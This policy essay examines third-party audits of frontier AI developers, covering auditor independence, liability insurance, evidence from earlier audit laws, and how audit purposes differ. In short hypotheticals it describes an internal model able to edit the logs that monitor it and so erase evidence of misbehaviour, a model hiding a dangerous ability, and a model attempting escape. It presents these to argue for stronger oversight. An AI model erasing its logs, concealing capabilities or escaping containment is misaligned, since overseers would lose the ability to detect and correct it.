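The same auditors behaved differently under different incentives, which is the finding most relevant to AI. Auditors in Gujarat already needed professional qualifications, had term limits and could lose their certificates, but these safeguards had failed. SB 315's requirements that auditors be competent and have no financial interest in the client are safeguards of the same kind, and legislators should not expect them to be enough.

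The repeat checks would work better for a compliance audit than for an adequacy assessment. A second team can measure the same chimney two weeks later and expect a similar result, and it can also check whether a developer ran a required test before releasing a model. But experts can disagree about whether that test was demanding enough, so comparing a second expert's opinion with the first's doesn't prove whether the first expert was honest. A bonus for accuracy would then reward auditors for guessing what the second expert thinks.

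The experiment also differed in scale, with 473 plants and, depending on the year, 34 or 42 audit firms. If ten AI developers each had one audit a year, repeating 20% of the audits would mean two repeats, far too few to rank the auditors by accuracy. But with so few audits, an overseer could repeat part of every one. The developer would have to preserve old models and logs, because a second team could not otherwise retest a system that the company had since replaced.

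Random assignment would also be harder. Perhaps only three or four firms could audit a frontier developer, and some will already have worked for it. A new auditor has a lot to learn about each company, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for complicated clients. They also expect auditors in a concentrated market to care more about their reputations, but they add that recent American history shows this is not enough without regulatory oversight.

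The experiment is least encouraging about enforcement. In the year before it began, the regulator had cut off water or power to about 10% of the plants. The worst polluters feared honest reports because officials acted on those reports. Illinois's fines are too small to frighten a large developer, so an honest auditor might change very little there. Even in Gujarat, about 30% of the plants filed no audit in a given year, with or without the reform, although the law allowed the state to close plants for failing to file.

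### Making auditors less dependent

| Remedy | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public overseer of auditors | Developer | Developer | Auditors still need to please the client |
| Assignment by the state | State | Developer, at a set rate | Few qualified auditors, and officials may misuse the choice |
| Pooled fees | Developer, unless the state assigns | A common fund | Developers can still shop for leniency |
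| Licensing under the FRONTIER Act | Developer, from licensed firms | Developer | Officials may hesitate to revoke a scarce licence |
| Compulsory liability insurance | Insurer | Insurer, out of premiums | Little at stake in the very largest losses |

After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which put auditors of public companies under a nonprofit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board decides who may audit these companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former heads of the US securities regulator wanted to force companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Companies still choose and pay their auditors.

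Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It could have a second firm redo an audit with the same access, and could pay more than government salaries to attract experts. To keep it from serving the industry, they would fill much of its board with people from outside both AI and auditing. Weil doubts this can work, because a government able to second-guess auditors' technical judgments would have little need for private auditors. This objection is too strong, since checking a sample of audits takes far fewer experts than performing all of them. The UK's AI Security Institute, which reports more than 100 technical staff, shows that a government can hire such experts, though an overseer without them would only check paperwork.

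State assignment of auditors and pooled fees work much better together. If the state assigns the auditor at a set fee, a developer can't reward leniency with next year's contract. A common fund doesn't prevent this if the developer still chooses the auditor, because the developer then controls who gets the money. A fund alone does solve the problem that auditors competing on price may skip work, as they did in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues mention an industry levy or a regulator-run pool but recommend no particular payment model because the evidence is so limited.

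An official who chooses auditors could send a harsh one to a developer that has annoyed the government. Drawing auditors at random from a list of qualified firms would mostly prevent this. Developers would need a right to object to an auditor with a conflict of interest, but if they could object for any reason, they could keep rejecting auditors until they drew a lenient one.

The FRONTIER Act would leave developers to choose and pay their IVOs, and would rely on licensing to keep the IVOs honest. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing and overseeing them. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's auditing office, would report every year on the IVO market and its independence from the AI industry. The report would help Congress notice if IVOs had become too friendly with developers, but it would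 cover the market as a whole and would not itself punish anyone.

The threat of losing a licence is also weaker when there are few licensees. Suppose the government has licensed three IVOs, and one of them has been too lenient with two large developers. Revoking its licence would leave both developers without an assessor until another IVO had room for them, so officials might well prefer a quiet warning. Smaller penalties, such as fines or a ban on new clients, would be easier to use and therefore more believable.

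### The insurance alternative

Weil would give the examiner's job to insurers, which lose money if they misjudge a developer's risk. The government would require frontier developers to carry liability insurance to compensate people they harm. Before selling a policy, an insurer would examine the developer's models and safeguards, perhaps with help from specialist evaluators, and set a price. An insurer that was too lenient would charge too little and lose money on claims, while one that was too harsh could lose the client to another insurer. Because the insurer would be responsible for claims for as long as the policy ran, it would keep monitoring the developer and could refuse to continue cover until the developer fixed a problem.

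The precedent is UL, the testing company whose safety mark appears on billions of products. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed to know which electrical equipment was likely to cause fires in the buildings they covered. Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests, but Weil argues that this arrangement still works because faulty appliances usually injure the customers who bought them. AI accidents often hurt people other than the customer, so customers have less reason to insist on a strict test.

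Insurance would also make developers care about losses larger than their own assets, since an insurer that may have to pay those losses will charge for the risk. And the government would need much less expertise, because officials would not have to decide which models were safe. They would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims.

Insurers have almost no history of AI disasters from which to calculate premiums. Weil replies that they covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a record of losses. Insurers charge more when they cannot judge a risk, so a secretive developer would pay more and could lower its premium by giving evaluators access. Policies would last a year and cover the whole company. A major change, such as a new frontier training run or the release of a model's weights, would trigger a new assessment.

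Insurers don't always behave this well. Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI risks, reviews cases in which insurers made clients safer and cases in which they did not in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* Insurance can make a client less careful, because the insurer will pay for accidents. Insurers trying to win customers in a new market may also charge too little at first and wait to see what claims arrive, much like auditors who compete by being lenient. A post from the Institute for Law & AI also raises the worry that insurers might protect clients through legal manoeuvres instead of preventing harm.

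The details of the requirement therefore matter. Trout expects little from requiring many AI companies to buy about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm, because insurers would exclude catastrophes where they could and the largest developers would buy policies from their own insurance subsidiaries. Trout would instead require a few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes, and ban the use of such subsidiaries.

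Insurers probably wouldn't sell this much cover. Insurers told Trout that policies of up to a few hundred million dollars might cost 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. A $300 million policy would then cost $18 million to $30 million a year, several times the price of even a $5 million audit. Trout expects the market to fail for policies much above $500 million. Some insurers are already retreating from AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends starting with a federal database of AI incidents, because insurers lack data on how often losses happen and how large they are.

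Trout's preferred solution is a mutual, an insurer that the developers own together. If that failed, the government could force insurance companies to share the risk in a pool. The nuclear industry has both. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases its premiums partly on what it finds.

In a mutual, developers would own the body that judges them, which seems to bring back the original problem. But each member would have to help pay for the others' accidents, so developers should watch one another closely for accidents the mutual would cover. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) makes a similar argument for shared liability among AI firms, and notes that many of the largest US law firms have formed mutuals even though they compete and could buy insurance elsewhere. However, the members might all prefer low standards for disasters that would exceed the mutual's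 funds.

### Losses too large to insure

Weil accepts that insurance does not solve the problem of extreme catastrophes. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and no private insurer could pay for anything comparable. An insurer that would go bankrupt in such a disaster has no more reason to worry about it than a paid auditor has. Its premiums would hardly reflect the risk, and a low premium could itself give false assurance.

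The problem begins well below trillions of dollars. In the earlier calculation, a $5 million audit prevented on average 0.12% of a possible loss each year. An insurer that had promised to pay at most $2 billion would therefore save only $2.4 million a year, so it would not buy the audit. (The audit might also prevent smaller claims, which would make it somewhat more attractive.)

There are several proposals for covering larger losses:

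- Every developer could have to contribute after a catastrophe that one of them caused. American nuclear operators already share liability in this way under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957.
- The government could pay losses above a certain level, as it does for terrorism insurance. CSIS wants Congress to prepare such a scheme for AI and introduce it in stages.
- Trout (2024) would have the government cover the losses directly and charge developers according to their risk, so that their incentives did not depend on an insurer.
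- Developers could issue catastrophe bonds, according to AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*. Investors put up the money in advance and receive regular payments, but can lose it if a defined disaster occurs.

These would give someone a financial reason to prevent a wider range of losses. None would work for a catastrophe that destroyed the government or the courts. Weil suggests courts could also impose punitive damages after a near miss, based on the disaster that almost happened, so that the developer pays while it still can.

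Weil's best reply is that the same precautions often prevent both small and large disasters. Better containment might have stopped July's break-in at Hugging Face, and it would also matter if a far more dangerous model tried to escape. This seems right for security and monitoring, but it is less convincing for a model that hides a dangerous ability, because such a model might cause no small accidents for an insurer to learn from. Trout finds that insurers are fairly good at pricing dangers they have thought about, but that the September 11 attacks and the long pandemic lockdowns caught them unprepared.

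Weil therefore wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments, with liability for false ones, and wants public oversight of the extreme risks that premiums don't reflect. Insurance would make auditors less dependent on developers, but someone without a stake in the premium would still have to examine those risks.

### The cost of false comfort

Independence does not remove the second half of the critics' case. An honest auditor can miss a flaw, and people may still relax when they read the report. A hospital might connect a model to more of its systems, or an official might cancel an inspection. The earlier formula for the benefit of an audit left this out. Let c be the increase in the yearly chance of a severe incident because people trust the audit too much. Then

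net benefit = (p × d × f − c) × L − cost of the audit

In the earlier example, p × d × f, the yearly chance that the audit prevents an incident, is 0.12%. If the loss L is $10 billion, the audit prevents an expected $12 million in losses a year and costs $5 million, so society gains $7 million. That gain disappears if c reaches 0.07 percentage points ($7 million divided by $10 billion). The yearly risk from fixable flaws would only have to rise from 0.5% to 0.57%.

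Weaker audits leave even less room. The figures below are again invented, and they keep p, f and the $10 billion loss the same.

| Audit | Share of flaws detected (d) | Cost | Yearly gain before false comfort | Added yearly risk that cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough and candid | 0.30 | $5 million | $7 million | 0.07 percentage points |
| Same price, lenient auditor | 0.15 | $5 million | $1 million | 0.01 percentage points |
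| Cheap and shallow | 0.10 | $1 million | $3 million | 0.03 percentage points |

Leniency does damage twice, since the auditor finds or reports fewer flaws and also produces a cleaner report for people to trust.

Nobody has measured c for AI, and it could be close to zero. Audits can only make people less careful if they were careful before, and few outsiders currently have the access to check a frontier developer closely. Bad audits also do not always reassure people. Gujarat's regulator knew that the audit reports it received were unreliable and barely read them, so the old system wasted money without creating much false assurance. Wirecard's audits were more dangerous because its auditor, EY, had a good reputation. The risk is therefore likely to grow as AI auditors become more respected, unless the quality of their work improves too.

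Laws can also give developers legal protection in return for a clean report. Weil describes a failed California bill, SB 813, that would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private body. Connecticut has passed a milder version, a pilot scheme in which certification by an IVO helps a company in court without protecting it completely. A developer with such protection has less to lose from an accident, so c could rise even if nobody believed the certificate. Brundage and colleagues warn that broad legal protection in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off, but SB 315 offers no such protection.

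Clearer reports would help with the rest. Desai points out that customers may mistake a narrow finding for approval of the whole system, and wants auditors to state what they left out. Brundage and colleagues would also have findings lapse automatically when the facts behind them change. If a developer replaced the model in March, a customer who looked up the audit in April would see that it no longer applied.

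## What earlier audit laws show about compulsion

A mandate adds nothing if every firm that obeys it would have hired an auditor anyway, and it adds little if unwilling firms can avoid it. The Gujarat experiment compared two versions of a compulsory audit, and the EU's platform audits have no voluntary counterpart, so neither isolates the effect of compulsion.

Three other laws are closer matches. Since 2023 New York City has required audits of software that screens job applicants. In 2004 Britain let thousands of small companies drop an audit that had been compulsory. American law requires auditors to examine the internal controls of larger public companies but exempts smaller ones. That requirement is the closest match to an audit of a developer's safety controls.

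### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 bars an employer in the city from using an "automated employment decision tool," such as software that scores CVs, unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 5, 2023. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

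The audit is mostly arithmetic. If a tool advances 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the "impact ratio" for women is 35 ÷ 50, or 0.70. Federal regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that posts a ratio of 0.70 and keeps using the tool has complied. The law's supporters expected that applicants would avoid biased employers and that embarrassment would lead employers to choose fairer software.

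Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked whether employers were posting the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They and the researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14, or about 5%, had posted an audit.

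No posted audit was found for 95% of employers, but Wright and colleagues say that nobody can know how many of them broke the law. An employer may not use the kind of software the law covers, may never have heard of the law, or may have hidden the report where a student could not find it. It may also have decided that the law does not cover its software. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the absence of a posted audit "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell an exempt firm from one that is breaking the law.

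The sample also leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. They searched about four months after enforcement began, and more audits appeared later.

**Employers could decide they were exempt.** The law applies only if a tool replaces human judgement or "substantially" assists it. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that ranks applicants purely by score therefore needs an audit, while one that uses the same software but whose managers say they treat the score as one factor among several does not. Outsiders cannot check what the managers actually do. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, explains in *New York Lawmakers Aim to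 Close Loopholes* that employers fall outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role in the decision.

Lobbying helped create the loophole. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, read the public comments on the city's draft rules and found that software vendors had pressed for narrower definitions. Civil society groups had warned that the "substantially assist" test would let employers declare themselves exempt. Wright and colleagues propose instead covering any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer claims to use it.

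The posted results look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8, yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would fall below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report containing ratios below 0.8, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

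An employer with a bad audit result has a financial reason to hide it. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, while a posted ratio of 0.70 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more. The law led employers who hid their results to conduct audits they might not otherwise have done, but the public learned nothing from those audits.

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, mostly people who offer audits or related services under Local Law 144. They described a basic mistake in the law's design. It binds the employer, but the vendor that built the software often holds the data and has no obligation to the auditor. Non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers blocked access to some of the data. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor" to get the necessary records.

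The auditors also had a lot of freedom. One said that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick the rows of data that would give "stellar results." Another described a client that had no data on applicants' gender and assumed a 50/50 split because the national population is about half female. Some employers had used another department of the same company as the "independent" auditor. These anecdotes come from a small group, and not every firm with published audits agreed to take part, but they describe problems that a reader of the finished reports could not have seen.

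**Weak enforcement.** In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief financial watchdog, published a review of New York City's first two years of enforcing Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, and called the enforcement "ineffective." The city relied on complaints from the public. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that when the Comptroller's staff tested the complaints hotline, 75% of their calls never reached the right department. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

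The department had also read the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff read the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, including some about the auditor's independence and the quality of the data. The department had not consulted the city's own technology office about possible violations, though the office could have helped.

Researchers had already identified all 32 companies as having posted an audit, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that posted none. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had done little to look for any. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. However, Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, report that the department cited a lack of resources in refusing to create a process for finding violators without waiting for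 complaints.

The law may still have changed some employers' behaviour. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, and an auditor told Groves and colleagues that clients had begun to document their AI systems properly. Neither example shows that employers discriminate less, since a human recruiter may be more biased than the software. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) now requires a study of how the tools affect employees, which the audits have not established.

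### British companies that could drop their audits

New York's experience shows how firms avoid a new audit requirement. Britain offers evidence on what happens when a requirement ends, because in 2004 the government let thousands of small private companies choose whether to have their accounts audited, which had been compulsory every year.

*Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits* (Lennox and Pittman, 2011) followed 5,139 of these companies through the change. Lennox's short account for Singapore's accounting profession, ISCA's *Voluntary Versus Mandatory Audits*, reports that 3,440 (67%) kept the audit in the first year and 1,699 (33%) dropped it immediately. The law had therefore been making about a third of the companies have audits they did not want.

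The study's main question was what credit-rating agencies learned from the choice. Companies that kept the audit provide a good test, because an auditor had checked their accounts both before and after the change, and the only new fact was that they had volunteered. Their credit ratings rose, even after the researchers allowed for changes in the economy and in each company's size and performance. This is good evidence for the signalling argument, that choosing an audit reveals something a compulsory audit cannot.

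Ratings fell for the companies that dropped the audit. These companies lost the auditor's assurance and also revealed that they had not wanted it, and the study cannot separate the effects of the two.

Audit fees suggest that a law can get every company audited without ensuring that the reluctant ones are audited well. In 2003, the last compulsory year, companies that would later keep the audit paid an average of £5,680 for it, while those that would drop it paid £4,270. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for the company's size and the audit firm it used. Lennox concludes that the reluctant companies had been minimising the cost. A low fee does not prove that the audit was poor, but ProMarket's *Mandatory Audits* describes research in which Matthias Breuer, Anthony Le and Felix Vetter found that companies turn to lower-quality auditors when a government forces them to buy an audit,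 and that the promised benefits are hard to find.

The study provides less evidence on whether the audits were beneficial. A credit rating is an agency's opinion, and a higher one doesn't show that a company's accounts were more accurate or that it was less likely to fail. The published figures on which companies kept the audit cover only the first year, and some companies may have changed their decision later.

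Lennox's own reasoning limits how far opponents of AI mandates can use the result. An audit may benefit people who do not pay for it, such as lenders and future shareholders, so companies may buy too few audits without a mandate. Lennox argues that this matters little when few outsiders benefit, as may be true of a small private firm. It matters much more for a frontier developer, whose mistakes could injure people who were never its customers.

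Losing the signal that a voluntary audit sends would also matter less for frontier AI developers. A rating agency that covers thousands of obscure companies needs clues that are easy to get, such as whether a company chose to be audited, but investors and officials can study each of the few frontier developers individually.

### US audits of internal controls

An internal control is a procedure for preventing or catching mistakes. In a finance department, for example, the person who approves a payment should not be able to send it. A comparable safety control would stop a developer's product team from releasing a model until someone outside the team had approved the test results.

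Section 404(a) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the managers of every public company to assess the company's controls over its financial reporting. Section 404(b) also requires an outside auditor to test those controls and give an opinion on whether they work, but smaller companies are exempt. Comparing exempt and non-exempt companies therefore gives a rough idea of what the auditor contributes. State AI laws differ in a similar way, since New York and California rely on what developers report about themselves and Illinois adds an auditor.

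Most of the evidence comes from *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The duty depends mainly on a company's public float, the market value of the shares that public investors hold. Companies with a float below $75 million are exempt, as are those with a float below $700 million and revenue under $100 million. Many newly listed companies are also exempt for up to five years.

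Auditors don't bill separately for this work, so GAO estimated its cost by looking at 98 companies that grew out of the exemption between 2020 and 2022. It left out any that had chosen the extra audit beforehand. The median company's total audit fee rose by $219,000, or 13%, in the year the duty began, and by a further $47,000 the next year. After allowing for revenue, GAO estimated that losing the exemption raised fees by 19%. Fees had also risen by $80,000 in the year before the duty began, partly because some companies prepare early.

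The burden was heavier in the rule's early years. GAO cites a study in which fees rose by more than 50% when companies first became subject to the rule between 2004 and 2007, compared with about 8% for companies already covered. In 2007 the board that oversees auditors replaced its first standard with one that dropped procedures it considered unnecessary. The two estimates come from different samples, but they suggest that a new audit regime may be most expensive at the start, while auditors and clients are still learning which tests matter.

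Audit fees don't include what companies spend internally on staff and software. A 2023 survey by the consultancy Protiviti, which GAO also cites, put this at about $1.8 million a year for companies with revenue above $10 billion, or less than 0.02% of their revenue. Small companies pay far more relative to their revenue. Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* reported GAO's earlier finding that the smallest public companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents at companies worth more than $1 billion.

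If outside audits of controls work, companies that have them should make fewer serious accounting errors. One measure is how often companies must issue material restatements, which correct accounts they have already published. GAO reproduces these averages for 2014 to 2016 from an analysis by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets.

| Type of company | Outside audit of controls? | Material restatements per year |
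|---|---|---|
| Small, established | No | 2.5% |
| Medium-sized | Yes | 2.7% |
| Largest | Yes | 1.5% |
| Newly listed "emerging growth" companies | No | 4.0% |

Companies without the audit have the highest restatement rate and companies with it have the lowest, as supporters would hope. But the largest companies also have the best-staffed finance departments, and newly listed ones are still building theirs. The fairest comparison is probably between the small established companies and the medium-sized ones, where the difference almost disappears. Even that comparison is imperfect, because a good auditor may cause restatements by uncovering old errors.

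In GAO's sample of 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023, 73% of the exempt companies reported both ineffective controls and specific material weaknesses, compared with 59% of the others. With only 56 companies in one group and 44 in the other, that gap could easily be chance. The sample also includes only companies that had already made a serious error, so it cannot show that exempt companies make more of them.

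Two other studies in GAO's review examine whether auditors give any warning. The first found that, among companies that later had to restate their accounts, the auditor had criticised the controls in 34% of cases, either while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. In the other 66%, the auditor had approved the controls and changed that opinion only after the problem became public. The second study found that auditors had reported serious weaknesses before 36 of 127 frauds (28%), and that such reports made the discovery of fraud within three years more likely.

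An auditor's criticism is therefore a useful warning, but approval is much weaker evidence that all is well. This is a reason to expect less from the first audits of AI developers. Financial auditors had a detailed standard, a clear definition of failure and a regulator inspecting their work, yet they still approved the controls at most of the companies whose accounts later proved wrong. SB 315 also requires an assessment of internal controls, but without any of those three supports.

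Some benefits are harder to measure. Members of company audit committees told GAO that the outside audit made their accounting more disciplined, and several said it raised investors' confidence. Investors seem to demand a lower share price from newly listed companies that disclose less. However, Congress relaxed several disclosure rules for those companies at once, so nobody can say how much of the lower price comes from the missing audit.

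Congress exempted the smallest companies from section 404(b) permanently in 2010 and many newly listed ones in 2012, and the SEC exempted low-revenue companies in 2020. The evidence did not always support these exemptions. In 2011, SEC staff studied companies with a public float between $75 million and $250 million and found no specific evidence that the savings from exempting them would justify the loss of investor protection, according to Claims Journal's *Mid-size Companies Should Comply with Sarbanes-Oxley* (2011).

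In May 2026 the SEC proposed a much larger exemption. Only companies with a public float above $2 billion for two consecutive years would need the outside audit of controls, according to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026). The SEC estimates that this would newly exempt 26.7% of registered companies, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objected that going without the audit would become the default for about 81% of the domestic companies in the SEC's analysis. But the proposal would still require the audit for the largest companies, which are most like frontier developers.

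### Applying the evidence to a few very large developers

**Coverage.** Under Local Law 144, a company can avoid coverage by changing how it describes its managers' use of a score. This is the law's worst fault, and it should be easy to avoid in a law for frontier developers. Illinois's SB 315 bases coverage on the computing power used in training and on annual revenue, neither of which a company can change by redescribing its practices. Few companies come close to the thresholds, so a state could publish a list of those it considers covered and invite them to object. SB 315 also puts the duty on the company that built the model, which holds most of the records an auditor needs. An auditor might still struggle to get logs from a cloud provider or an outside testing contractor.

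Developers could still use discretion in deciding which models their own frameworks cover, though. xAI argued that its limit on lying did not apply to a coding model, much as 23 of the 26 employers said that Local Law 144 did not apply to them. A law can't anticipate every such argument, but it could require the auditor to list each model that the developer treated as exempt, with the reason. Readers would then know which models were excluded, whereas job applicants in New York don't know which employers consider themselves exempt.

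**Enforcement.** With perhaps ten companies covered, an official could easily check which ones had failed to publish an audit by the deadline. A missing report would be evidence of a breach, so the state would not need complaints from the public. A developer with something very damaging to hide might still prefer Illinois's fine of up to $1 million, just as some New York employers apparently preferred the risk of a fine to posting their results. But people would notice the missing audit, and British rating agencies marked companies down for dropping an audit even when that was legal.

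Illinois officials will find it harder to judge the reports than to count them. New York City's officials missed most of the potential problems in documents that consist largely of short tables of ratios. Illinois officials will have to assess long, technical and partly redacted accounts of how companies control their models, so the state should pay for at least a few experts to read them.

Politicians exempted small companies from section 404(b) because of the cost, but cost is a weak objection to auditing very large companies. For a developer just above Illinois's revenue threshold, a $1 million audit would cost only 0.2% of revenue. The SEC has long held that larger companies are better able to bear heavier duties, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations*. Legislators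 should also expect the first year to be the most expensive and not judge the law on that year's bills alone.

For companies this large, an audit that is too cheap is more dangerous than one that is too expensive. The British companies that did not want an audit paid about a quarter less for it than those that did, and a developer that resents Illinois's law could look for the least demanding auditor that meets the legal minimum. American public companies already disclose what they pay their auditors, which is how GAO could measure the cost of section 404(b). If AI developers had to publish their audit fees and hours, an official could see, for example, that one developer's audit took 400 hours and a similar rival's took 4,000, and could ask the first developer to explain the difference.

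## Where the three rationales call for different audits

Public safety, accountability and regulatory insight all require an auditor who is independent of the developer, reads its confidential records and questions its staff. Beyond that, their requirements conflict. An auditor with 4,000 hours at one developer has to choose how to use them, and a single audit designed for all three purposes could serve each of them poorly.

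Brundage and colleagues also distinguish between motives for auditing. Some audits inform a private decision, such as whether to buy a product, while others have to make a company's commitment believable to people who have little reason to trust it. If every audit had to provide the same assurance, they argue, audits would be either too weak where the most assurance is needed or too burdensome where a lighter check would do. This is one reason they propose several AI Assurance Levels.

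The level of assurance needed likewise depends on the rationale. An official studying how developers generally protect their model weights can tolerate a mistake in one report, because the others will still show the pattern. An official deciding whether a dangerous model may keep running needs much more certainty. But an assurance level describes only the auditor's confidence and doesn't identify the question the auditor answered.

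### Seven design choices

| Design choice | Public safety | Accountability | Regulatory insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard applied | How much risk is acceptable, whatever the developer promised | The developer's own framework and public statements | No pass mark, but the same questions for every developer |
| What the auditor examines | Whatever could do the most harm, including internal models | Each promise and the records that show whether the developer kept it | The same topics everywhere, plus anything unexpected |
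| When | Before risky steps, with monitoring in between | After the fact, usually once a year | At regular intervals, and after incidents |
| Depth of access | Models with their safeguards off, security systems and staff | Test records, release dates, minutes and some interviews | Broad, with enough technical detail to explain causes |
| Who gets the full report | The developer and an official who can act quickly | The company's board and the enforcer | Regulators and perhaps vetted researchers |
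| How much is public | Little until the developer has fixed the flaws | The verdict and every material breach, with the company named | Patterns across the industry, perhaps without names |
| What follows a bad finding | The developer fixes the problem or stops | Correction, publicity and possibly a fine | Officials investigate further or change the rules |

The standard an auditor applies determines much of the rest of the audit. An auditor checking whether a company kept its promises can list them and ask for the matching records. An auditor judging whether safeguards are adequate has to start from what could go wrong, so almost anything in the company may be relevant.

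The access that each purpose requires differs for the same reason. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, divide the possible evidence into four kinds:

- Structural evidence, such as an organisation chart, describes how a company intends to govern itself.
- Procedural evidence, such as internal reports, describes how it puts those intentions into practice.
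- Operational evidence, such as staff interviews, helps to establish whether people follow the procedures.
- Technical evidence comes from the models, monitoring systems and code.

The paper's "minimalist" review uses only structural evidence. Such a review might confirm that a safety committee exists, but not that it met before a release, so it would be too weak even for accountability. Procedural and operational evidence would answer most questions about whether a firm kept its commitments. A safety assessor also needs technical evidence.

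The rationales' different demands on timing are easier to reconcile. A yearly audit is often soon enough to show that a company broke a commitment, but it may come far too late to prevent harm. Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the schedule to how quickly the thing being audited changes. An auditor might review a company's governance once or twice a year and its training decisions when they happen, while software monitors changes to its products.

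Good records help with all three purposes. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, warns that oversight begins too late if developers don't keep records as events happen. An auditor who arrives in December can judge a March decision much more reliably from notes staff wrote at the time than from what they remember.

### One developer, three auditors

Suppose a developer's framework promises to test whether each model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks before selling it, and promises that managers will "consider" the risks of models that only staff use. The developer keeps both promises: it tests all six of that year's releases before sale, and its managers discuss internal use at a meeting in March.

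The company's engineers use a more powerful internal model to write code. That model has permission to edit the logs of its own actions, so it could erase the evidence if it did something dangerous. The framework does not mention who may edit the logs.

A compliance auditor compares the test results with the six release dates, reads the minutes of the March meeting and correctly reports that the developer complied. The auditor might notice the problem with the logs while examining internal controls, but has no particular reason to look for it.

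An adequacy assessor asks how the developer would find out if the internal model misbehaved. The developer would rely on logs that the model can change, so the assessor fails the developer and recommends copying the logs to a system the model cannot reach.

An auditor whose purpose is regulatory insight asks every developer whether any model can alter the records used to monitor it. Suppose the answer is yes at this developer and at three of the other five. The auditor reports this to officials without judging whether any of the six is safe. Officials then know that the problem is common, which an audit of one company could not have shown, and can write one rule for all developers.

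An auditor who only recorded a flaw that lets a model erase its logs would be hard to defend if the model erased them a week later. Even an audit designed only to give regulators insight should require the auditor to tell the developer immediately and, if the danger is urgent, to alert someone who can act. The auditor then has to judge how dangerous the flaw is, which is partly an adequacy assessment.

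The evaluator METR has already carried out something close to an insight audit. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning, along with confidential information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR prepared a private report for each company, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence it used.

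Buck's *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* classifies METR's public report as one that deliberately made companies very hard to compare. (Buck works at Redwood, which has itself reviewed developers' safety arguments.) This choice probably made it easier for four competitors to take part, but a customer who wants to know which of them has a particular problem needs a different kind of report.

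### A strict promise, harmlessly broken

Now suppose a second developer has a much stricter framework. The developer promises to rerun all its safety tests after every change to a model, however small, before releasing the new version to customers. An engineer fixes a bug that made the model misformat dates and releases the fix without rerunning the tests. The developer runs them nine days later and gets the same results as before.

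Suppose a developer breaks its own rule by not rerunning its tests after a small change to a model. An auditor checking whether the developer keeps its commitments would report a breach. An auditor assessing whether its safety measures are adequate would be unconcerned, and might even advise the developer to drop the rule and use the testers' time better. An auditor gathering information for regulators would report that the developer reran the tests after 180 other small changes that year and the results never changed, which would be useful to officials considering requiring such reruns by law.

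The compliance auditor should report a breach even if it seems harmless. Deciding that a breach was harmless is a judgement about safety, and any developer that breaks a promise can say that no harm came of it. The auditor should describe the consequences separately, so that readers can decide how much the breach matters.

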